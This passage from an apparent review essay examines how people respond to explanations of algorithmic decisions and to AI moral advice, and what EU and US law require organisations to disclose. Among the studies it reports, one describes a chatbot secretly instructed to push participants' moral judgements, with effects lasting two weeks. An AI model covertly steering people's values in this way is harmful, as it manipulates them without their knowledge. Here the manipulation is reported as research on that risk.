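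People preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, people tended to think it fairer to keep the difference. This is strange, because equal accuracy would have been better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Perhaps people doubted that equal accuracy was achievable, or took the difference to be a fact of nature. Tong and colleagues recruited largely through an engineering department and groups for data scientists, so other people might answer differently.

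Nobody told the participants why cancer was harder to detect in one group, so they had to guess the reason. A recruiter who learns that carers rarely get interviews also has to guess why. If he assumes that carers have fallen behind in their work, he may think the result is fair.

### Putting a measure of bias on the screen

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 Americans with no special expertise decided whether to grant parole to convicted offenders. Each person made decisions in three conditions: alone, with recommendations from software, and with recommendations plus a chart. The chart gave a direct measure of the software's bias and showed which ethnic group it disadvantaged and how much each factor contributed. The order of the conditions varied from person to person.

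The researchers measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white offenders, and between men and women. Both gaps shrank by a large and statistically significant amount. The last row of the table, which I calculated myself, is the reason to doubt that the chart caused the reductions.

| | No advice | Advice | Advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
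| Gap between Black and white offenders (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap between men and women (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60 per cent of the time (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

With only eight decisions, a person judges four Black and four white offenders, and one lucky guess changes her accuracy for a group by 25 percentage points, so even an unbiased person will usually show a large gap between the groups. With 32 decisions, luck has less effect and the gap shrinks. The gaps that Daish and colleagues found are about as large as luck alone would produce, or slightly smaller. They say that a simulation before the experiment showed no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

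Their other main result has a similar weakness. The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45.3 per cent without advice to 53.5 per cent with advice and 62.8 per cent with the chart. This is a large effect, but overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent throughout. Half of the offenders in each condition had reoffended, so people who were right 60 per cent of the time must have made more correct refusals than incorrect ones. An average of 45.3 per cent is possible only if people who very rarely refused parole pulled it down, which can happen more easily with a set of eight decisions than with a set of 32.

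The experiment has other limits, most of which Daish and colleagues acknowledge. A random number generator produced the bias charts, so they did not describe any real model. The recommendations were balanced between the groups by design, and the chart added much less when people had these recommendations than when they judged unaided. People agreed with the software about as often with the chart as without it. They correctly identified the size of the bias 65 per cent of the time and its direction 60 per cent of the time, and found the software harder to use with the chart. A better test would give people equal numbers of decisions in every condition and check whether they follow a system less when the chart shows a large bias than when it shows a small one.

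### Professionals who knew about the bias

Recruiters might do better than members of the public, since choosing people is their job. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices, each between two real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

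Some participants had help from software that took gender and nationality into account. The researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected the grade. For example, a man might get two plus signs for being male and a woman two minus signs for being female. Other participants had help from software that ignored both traits, and the researchers told them so.

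The professionals followed the discriminatory software as often as the fair software. They did not follow either very closely, but both affected whom they favoured. Without software, they slightly favoured women. With the fair software this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory software they favoured men.

Some participants may have understood that gender counted and gone along with it, much like Dishaw's hedge fund manager, so we can't conclude that they failed to understand the screen. The 13 whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw it as their role to represent their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. Most participants would also have earned more by always following either system.

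Others may prefer not to find out whether a system is unfair. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They could look at an explanation of why the software considered one borrower riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had played a part. Many chose not to, especially when their bonuses depended on whether the borrowers repaid. Most experiments show people the explanation without giving them this choice, so they don't measure how often people would avoid it.

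These results suggest that our recruiter needs one plain statement more than a screen of charts, for example that the software takes 15 points off for any career gap and that most people with gaps were looking after children. People rarely discovered a discriminatory rule when the explanation left it out, and accurate details about other things made them less suspicious. They did object when they could see that gender played a part. But they could not tell which recommendations were wrong, so he would also need evidence about how well people with gaps do the job. His employer would also have to make clear that he may act on this information, because the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted better guidance on when to override the software.

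## Experiments on moral advice that comes with reasons

The explanations in the experiments above mostly gave people facts about a system and left the moral judgement to them. A language model can also state the moral considerations. Suppose the company's model tells the recruiter to interview the applicant because it would be unfair to penalise her for looking after a sick parent, and he interviews her. He may have seen that this is a good reason, or he may have followed the recommendation without thinking much about the reason.

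A person can make the same decision whether or not they weigh the reasons they are given, so researchers need a comparison. They can give some people a recommendation with reasons and others the same recommendation without them. If people weigh the reasons, the recommendation should be more persuasive with good reasons than with none.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, made this comparison with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In the main experiment, 663 people each judged a dilemma of this kind on a 100-point scale running from the selfish option to the altruistic one. They then asked an AI advisor about other problems and got helpful answers. Finally they saw its advice on the dilemma,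 which always favoured the selfish option, and judged the dilemma again. The advice came in three versions:

- with good reasons, for example that the extra $100 would be useful and the uncle would probably understand;
- with no reasons, only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma;
- with absurd reasons, for example that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

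The bare recommendation moved people's answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. The published averages imply that good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the selfish option. People who saw good reasons rated the advisor as more trustworthy and said they were more willing to follow it, but they hardly followed it any further.

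Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow moral advice if it "seems good enough", meaning that they check it for obvious faults and otherwise defer to it. People seem to check each piece of advice separately. In an earlier experiment with 490 people, some participants first met an advisor whose suggestions for dealing with lazy teammates included daily interpretive dance and potted plants. They thought poorly of the advisor, but its later, sensible advice influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else. In another experiment, with 189 people, the same advice was equally persuasive whether it was labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a man with a doctorate in philosophy.

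The main experiment is an imperfect test of whether people think. The restatement of the dilemma mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason for letting the uncle down, so even the "no reasons" group saw a reason. A bare recommendation can also make someone reconsider reasons she already knows. The experiment would have been more revealing if the good reasons had included something people were unlikely to have considered, as recruiters may not have considered why applicants have gaps in their résumés.

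*Justification optional* reports a similar result from a larger experiment with 1,269 people. Participants were no more likely to accept ChatGPT's advice about a moral dilemma when it came with an argument, whether or not they believed the advice came from a human moral advisor. The paper suggests that people welcome advice, with or without an argument, because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. A recruiter who has to choose between two deserving applicants might welcome it for the same reason.

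### An experiment in which reasons made a difference

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that adding reasons made people follow an AI more. They adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. Their 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Participants heard answers before giving their own, and in 12 of the dilemmas those answers went against common moral norms.

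One group heard these answers from actors posing as other participants on a video call. Another heard them from a supposed AI, which was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. A third group heard the same voice give the answers with a sentence or two of moral reasoning, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group answered without hearing anyone else.

The researchers scored how far people's answers were from the expected ones, so a lower score meant more conformity. The average was 1.56 for the AI without reasoning, 1.23 for the AI with reasoning and 1.12 for the human group. The last two did not differ significantly, so a brief justification seemed to give the AI about as much influence as a unanimous group of people.

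Participants also wrote their answers privately. In the human group, 56 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3 per cent in the group that heard the AI's reasoning. Venerina and colleagues infer that people in the AI group had genuinely changed their minds. But people who defer to a machine also have no reason to write a different answer in private. One participant thought the AI knew more about morality than they did, but also felt that they had made the decision entirely on their own. People who defer may therefore be unable to tell researchers that they are doing so.

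The experiment needs to be replicated, partly because the paper's description of its measure is confusing. The paper says the expected answers came from the control group, but also that the scripted answers contradicted the control group's answers. The main comparison also leaves out the control group, so it doesn't show whether the AI had any influence when it gave no reasoning.

If the result holds, it may still be compatible with what Landes and colleagues found. The scripted answers were strange, and people who heard them without reasoning tended to think the AI needed more training. A sentence about ethical principles may have been enough to make the same answers seem acceptable. In that case, reasons have little effect on how people judge advice that already sounds sensible, and they have the most effect when the advice sounds wrong, which is when a recruiter most needs to stay suspicious.

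### Arguments against a decision already made

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) gave two dilemmas to 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one other person. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge. After answering, each participant read aloud ChatGPT's arguments for the opposite answer.

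In the first dilemma 32 per cent of people reversed their judgement, and in the second 37 per cent. Older people reversed more often than younger people (39 per cent against 23 in the first dilemma and 41 against 32 in the second), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the footbridge dilemma, but not the other, the older people who reversed had lower scores on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who did not. People who had found a decision difficult were more likely to reverse it, but general trust in AI did not predict who would.

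Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older people used the arguments to save themselves mental effort. Unfamiliarity could also explain their responses, since only 12 per cent of them had used a language model before, compared with 84 per cent of the younger group. The experiment had no group that heard disagreement without reasons or got the same arguments from a person, so the reversals may owe more to being contradicted than to the arguments. A thoughtful person may well change her mind after hearing several arguments she had not considered. To find out whether these people had thought the arguments through or just given in, the researchers would have had to ask them which argument convinced them and why.

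### Choosing an advisor

People may also care which reasons they get. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain to choose between advisors that shared their values in different ways. Participants first read 21 short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to them. These ratings gave each participant a score on each of several basic values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, which here means caring for the people close to you.

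In each of eight everyday dilemmas, two of these values conflicted. The researchers treated the value a participant had scored higher on as the basis for her reasons, and the option it favoured as her decision. They then built three advisors for her. The table shows the advice for someone who puts benevolence above achievement and has to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The last column covers all eight dilemmas.

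| What the advisor shares with her | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants most liked the advisor that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like hearing an alternative that appeals to something they care about. That would be encouraging, because people who want only agreement have little use for reasons. But the researchers did not ask participants what they would do in the dilemmas. A woman who puts her friends first may still want to stay at home before an important presentation, and the "opposite"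 advice would then be what she hoped to hear.

Participants next considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and this time they could refuse all of them. They refused them all in 12 per cent of cases when they would only consult an advisor, 27 per cent when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38 per cent when it would act for them. The advisor that shared only their reasons was also no longer ahead of the others. Most people were still willing to let some advisor act for them, though agreeing to this is easier when the task is imaginary.

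These experiments measured which advisor people preferred. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure the deliberation that followed, and they did not test whether anyone thought harder about a dilemma or understood it better because of the advisor she chose.

### Advisors that ask questions

Philosophers disagree about what an artificial moral advisor should do. Some want it to correct people's biases, and a few would let it take over moral decisions altogether because they think a machine with better judgement would produce better results. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that it should prompt people to think for themselves rather than act as an authority.

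They illustrate the difference with two people deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, or he can point to the window. She learns the same fact either way, but her knowledge depends on his reliability if he tells her and on her own eyes if she looks. Likewise, a recruiter who avoids penalising carers only because the software advises against it loses his grounds as soon as he doubts the software.

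Pointing can also help when whoever does it knows nothing about the matter. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja got the statistics in her paper wrong, and she thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake. This makes the approach attractive for language models, whose stated reasons may not reflect how they reached an answer.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai therefore favour a "Socratic" advisor, which questions people instead of telling them what to do. They also hope it would keep people from losing moral skills through lack of practice, as drivers who always use satellite navigation can lose their sense of direction.

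The approach requires more of people than a verdict does. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai accept that patience, knowledge and ability limit what anyone can learn from it. A recruiter with thirty seconds for each application has too little time for a Socratic dialogue, and one with poor judgement may answer every question badly. Questions can also steer people towards an answer, and one like "Would you want to lose a job for nursing your mother?" is barely different from a recommendation.

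The most direct evidence on this design comes from *Beyond argumentation*, which reports two experiments with 5,000 people on disputed political issues in the United States. An AI prompted some participants to state the arguments for their position. This moderated extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health more than ordinary reflective writing did, and more than AI help with grammar or emotions. This result suggests that questions can make people reconsider. But a moderate opinion is not always better, and people can become less certain about an issue without understanding it any better.

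### New cases, without the advisor

If the recruiter has understood why the gap should not count, he should be able to judge the next case without the advisor. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai predict that people who merely follow an advisor will go back to deciding as they did before once it is gone. Two experiments suggest that the advisor's influence can continue after that point.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. The researchers had secretly instructed a chatbot to argue for leniency when someone's rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Two weeks later, the 47 people who returned still gave ratings closer to the chatbot's position than their original ones. Extreme ratings often drift towards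 the middle without persuasion, but the researchers say further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, so their new opinions may not have been well connected to the rest of their moral thinking.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules, such as a ban on harming people, and the other argued for whatever had the best overall result. People's judgements moved towards the principles of the chatbot they had talked to, and most of the change remained two weeks later. But in both experiments, the later test used the same cases as the conversation, so people could answer just by remembering their opinions.

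A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes closer to testing people on new cases. In it, 274 people rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never discussed. Some had first had similar conversations with a chatbot, while a control group had no chatbot. The chatbot that argued from rules strengthened people's leaning towards rules, and this stronger leaning was associated with less support for almost every policy. The other chatbot had no comparable effect.

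So an AI's moral influence can spread to new questions, but the pattern does not look much like understanding. The policies included wider access to abortion, restrictions on guns, compulsory organ donation and the death penalty. We would expect someone who had grasped a principle about harming people to distinguish between these, since the principle applies very differently to restricting guns and executing criminals. A general reluctance to change things would explain the results better, and Lyu and colleagues had predicted it.

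No published experiment appears to have tested whether reasoned moral advice helps people to judge new cases well and explain their judgements, the abilities that Hills's account of moral understanding requires. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give some recruiters a bare recommendation about a carer's employment gap, others the same recommendation with reasons, and others only questions. A few weeks later, all the recruiters would assess applicants who had gaps for other reasons, without the AI, and explain their decisions.

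## What affected people ask to know, and what the law makes organisations tell them

In most of these experiments, people could only react to explanations whose content researchers had chosen. Interviews give people more freedom to say what they want to know. Researchers at the University of Vienna ran two sets of interviews about the AMS algorithm, which Austria's public employment service had planned to use on job-seekers. It would have estimated each person's chances of finding work from details such as age, education, citizenship and, for women only, caring responsibilities. An employee would then have confirmed or corrected the result. People with good chances would have received less support, and the service would have referred people with poor chances to another facility. The service tested the algorithm briefly in 2018 but never put it into regular use, partly because of legal objections.

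### Six signs of understanding

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, explained this system to 30 people, including five job-seekers and five people who worked in employment services. All saw a flowchart that followed an invented job-seeker called Hannah through the process. Ten read written notes on the chart, ten heard a researcher talk them through it and could ask questions, and ten clicked on parts of it to learn more. The participants then discussed whether the system had treated other job-seekers fairly, and explained in their own words how it would handle new cases.

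Schmude and colleagues looked for six signs of understanding that the education writers Wiggins and McTighe proposed. On this view, someone who understands a subject can explain it, interpret it through stories or comparisons, apply it elsewhere, see it in perspective, empathise with other people and reflect on her own beliefs. The researchers call explaining, applying and taking perspective analytical, and the other three emotional.

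Nobody showed all six, though some combined as many as four in one answer. Job-seekers tended to respond with empathy, while people who had never dealt with the employment service tended to assess the system from a distance. One job-seeker objected that "you don't know the background of why they lost the job". The study classifies this as empathy, but it is also an accurate criticism, because the algorithm had no data on why people were out of work. The company's scorecard has the same fault, because it records career gaps but not the reasons for them.

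Everyone could give at least a basic opinion on fairness, but some gave little reason for theirs. A car mechanic who had read the notes called one result fair "because I was of the same opinion". Another mechanic, who had heard the spoken explanation, accepted that the job-seeker's chances were poor but thought the algorithm had put them too low. He also wondered whether the employee who had accepted the score was new to the job.

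People who heard the spoken explanation talked more and showed more of the emotional signs, while those who read the notes had more difficulty. This is weak evidence that conversation improves understanding, because people who talk more give researchers more chances to find signs of understanding. Participants also had to answer from memory, and 22 of the 30 had a university degree.

The six signs do not cover moral judgement. Schmude and colleagues found that none was a good fit for strong statements of value, such as one trainer's belief that algorithms do not belong in employment services. Someone could therefore show all six signs and still judge poorly whether the system is fair.

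### What people ask when they can ask anything

*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 24 people asked questions about a system while imagining that they were voting on whether to adopt it. Twelve considered the AMS algorithm, and twelve considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls and records how they sleep, eat and move. Participants had 15 minutes to ask a researcher anything they liked, then another 15 with a list of questions supplied by AI developers and designers.

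Participants asked nearly 400 questions. Almost half were about technical matters such as inputs, outputs and errors, though many of these came only after people had seen the list. They had already asked most of their questions about which details the AMS algorithm considered, how much weight each one carried and why it was included before seeing the list, so people seem to want to know this without prompting. They also asked who would have access to the data, how anyone could correct a mistake, and why the organisation wanted the system. This last question was more common for the AMS algorithm than for the wristband, which nearly everybody saw as useful and low in risk.

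Nine questions were about whether it was right to use the system. One employment counsellor, for example, asked whether anyone could really categorise every human being in such a scientific way. The researchers had prepared factual answers to other questions, but they gave no information in reply to these because they thought the answers depended on personal judgement.

This restraint makes sense in a study that tries not to influence people's votes. But another exchange in the same study shows that facts can help people with moral questions. When a counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the algorithm, the researcher explained that it was supposed to show how many jobs were available, but that it also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor found this "quite discriminatory". A number for the factor's weight would probably not have prompted that objection.

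People's ratings of their own understanding were much less informative. Before asking anything, only four of the 24 said that they did not understand the system well. One 80-year-old retiree explained a high rating by mentioning television programmes about AI. After half an hour of having their questions answered, most people's ratings had not changed and six had fallen, although nine people felt more confident about their vote. One job-seeker, who may well have understood more than before, said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Self-ratings can't distinguish people who have learned nothing from those who have discovered how much they didn't know.

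Some participants said they would probably not care about the system even if somebody used it on them. One job-seeker thought it represented the job agency's interests rather than job-seekers' interests. Khalili regards indifference to such decisions as a failure to realise one's moral capacity, but this job-seeker had already formed a moral view of the system and apparently saw no point in asking more. Another participant tried to leave the judgement to somebody else by asking whether the researcher would have voted for the system.

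People voting on a system may ask different questions from people it has just rejected. Only six of the questions were about how the system would handle a particular case, whereas our applicant would surely ask about her own case first.

### How people weigh moral factors

An organisation that wanted its software to reflect people's moral views could ask them to judge many cases, then fit a simple model to their answers. Researchers have proposed this for allocating donated kidneys. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out whether such models capture how people reason. Participants said which facts about patients should matter. They then made three choices, each between two patients, and explained their reasons. They were given six facts about each patient, including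 the years of life the patient would gain, dependants, time on the waiting list and any serious crimes.

Participants often agreed that a fact mattered but disagreed about why. Some counted time on the waiting list because it showed how urgently a patient needed a kidney, some because it showed how long she had been ill, and some because they thought it fair to help people in order. A few counted it only after about five years, when they thought a patient on dialysis was in real danger. One participant gave no extra weight to a second child, because losing a parent would cause enormous suffering either way. Others counted dependants only if they were young. Smoking and drinking mattered to some people as a sign of how well the patient would look after a new kidney, and to others because they held her responsible for her illness.

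A simple weighted sum, like the company's scorecard, cannot represent much of this. It adds the same number of points for each child, regardless of the child's age or the number of children. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or similar adjustments, and four changed their minds during the interview. One of them first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a model can be interpretable without weighing factors as people do.

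This is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to interpretable models in general. The company could add "no deduction for time spent caring for a relative" to its scorecard, and applicants could still follow the scorecard. Keswani and colleagues agree that rules come closer to how people reason, but they think covering every situation might take an unmanageable number of them. It is also debatable whether a model should copy people's reasoning so closely, since a fixed rule may treat patients more equally than someone who changes her mind halfway through an interview.

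Participants may also have been wrong about their own reasoning, like the people in Peters's example who defended a choice they had never made. Some confused the way they had chosen with the policy they would recommend. But the reasons they gave are useful even if those reasons did not cause their choices. A patient can argue with the claim that urgency should come first, but she can do very little with the fact that waiting time has a weight of 0.3.

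Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in these decisions, and 17 wanted people to use it cautiously, with a lot of human oversight. One liked the idea of following the computer's answer because they wouldn't have to "feel regret or guilt". This is the loss of responsibility that worries Baum and colleagues.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The people in the Vienna interviews had a researcher who tried to answer their questions, but CK, the woman in the Court of Justice of the European Union case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), had to go to court. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged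 the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

She had received only a score and a statement that the agency had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit standing was very good, which did not match the assessment that had lost her the contract.

In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law, but the agency still told her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the agency had already done enough. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert, who listed the minimum she needed to receive:

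- the data about her that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required.

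The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that people subject to fully automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced its result. Organisations must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data they used and how. The explanation is meant to let her give her point of view and contest the decision, which the judges reasoned she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

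The judges said that handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. They also said that a system's complexity was no excuse for not explaining it. For credit scoring, they suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

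The Court asked for the principles "actually applied", so it required explanations to be faithful as well as clear. The phrase "equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it did not explain how someone with a very good score could fail to qualify for a €10 contract. If the two results really differed, the agency has to explain why.

It is less clear how CK could check a new explanation. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, so she may have to rely on the authorities. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

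If our applicant had the same right, the company might write that she would have got an interview with 8.5 years of experience, which looks like the kind of statement the Court suggested. By itself, this should not satisfy the judgment, because it would not reveal that the company had also used her career gap. The company would probably satisfy it by writing that the gap had lowered her score by 15 points, even if it never said why gaps should count. Under the official guidelines that the Court quotes, organisations should give "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision, and most companies would find it easier to list their criteria.

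The company could also argue that the right does not apply to her. It covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and a recruiter rejected her after seeing the score.

### A right whose starting date is unclear

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would make that argument harder. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives its wording. The article covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even when a person was involved. The decision must have legal effects for someone or affect her to a similar degree, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

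High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so data protection law will probably continue to govern fully automated refusals like CK's.

It is hard to say when the right begins, but read literally, the Act has applied Article 86 since 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives this as the original date. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte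 confirms in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026.

However, the right to an explanation under Article 86 may have little effect before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A company could argue that until then no system falls under Article 86. A job applicant could reply that the article refers directly to a list of uses in an annex to the Act, and that this list already includes employment. Courts may have to decide who is right. The applicant may not even know that there is anything to ask about, because the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them has also been postponed.

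Under the amended Act, the rules apply to high-risk systems that were in use before the new starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, but private employers have no such deadline. If this exception extends to Article 86, a company that bought its hiring software in 2026 and never changed it might never have to give anyone an explanation under the Act.

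### Naming a factor and describing a method

An older and simpler American rule, Regulation B, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific main reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary on the rule allows the lender to leave out how or why a factor counted against her. The lender may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. The lender must name a factor that was a main reason even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

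Vredenburgh points out that employers do not have to send such notices. If they did, our applicant would have been told "career gap" without going to court. That would have been much better than her unexplained score, but she still would not have known how many points she lost for the gap, that its length made no difference, or why the company counted it.

The Australian welfare debts that Vredenburgh and Lazar discuss show how much a person can miss if she learns only which factor led to a decision. An American-style notice might have given the fruit picker in Vredenburgh's example "income" as the reason for her debt. A counterfactual explanation might have told her that she would have owed nothing if she had earned less that year. Both statements could have been true without revealing the mistake.

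She needed to hear that the government had spread her summer earnings evenly over the year, which briefly describes the principle it actually applied. But even this explanation would probably not have mentioned the old constitutional objection to averaging that Lazar reports.

### What people ask and what they can demand

The table compares some questions from the Vienna interviews, and others a rejected person might ask, with what each set of rules entitles her to know.

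| Question | EU data protection law, for fully automated decisions | Article 86, for high-risk systems | US credit notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did software play a part? | Yes | Yes, including its role | Not required |
| Which of my details counted? | Those the system used | The main elements of the decision | The main reasons |
| How did they count? | The procedure and principles applied | Perhaps, if this is a main element | Not required |
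| What would have changed the result? | Suggested by the Court, but not always required | Not mentioned | Not required |
| How can I challenge it? | By asking for a person to intervene and contesting the decision | By a separate complaint to a regulator | The notice names a regulator |
| Is it right to count this? | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The rules match the interviewees' questions most closely on which details count, and least closely on whether those details should count. Interviewees did not often ask directly whether details should count, but some of their other questions led to it, such as the counsellor's question about the regional labour market. They also wanted to know why a detail was in the system at all, and a company can comply with most of these rules without telling them.

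One reason for this gap is that a court can check whether a company named the factors it used much more easily than whether it gave a good moral argument for them. A duty to justify every factor might also lead companies to write reassuring text that had no influence on the decision. The rules also rest on the assumption that a person who knows the factors can raise the moral question herself, by contesting the decision or complaining.

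Our applicant could do this only in part. She knows why she was out of work, so she can object that the company should not penalise people for looking after a sick parent. But she would not learn from an explanation of her own score why other people had gaps or how well they do the job. Discrimination law may eventually oblige the company to defend its practice, but an applicant with only her own letter would struggle to find evidence of discrimination.

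The company could tell her more than the law requires. It could explain in two sentences that the software does not record why people have employment gaps, and that the company has no evidence that gaps make anyone a worse project manager. A company that had to include this in every rejection letter would probably stop deducting points for them.
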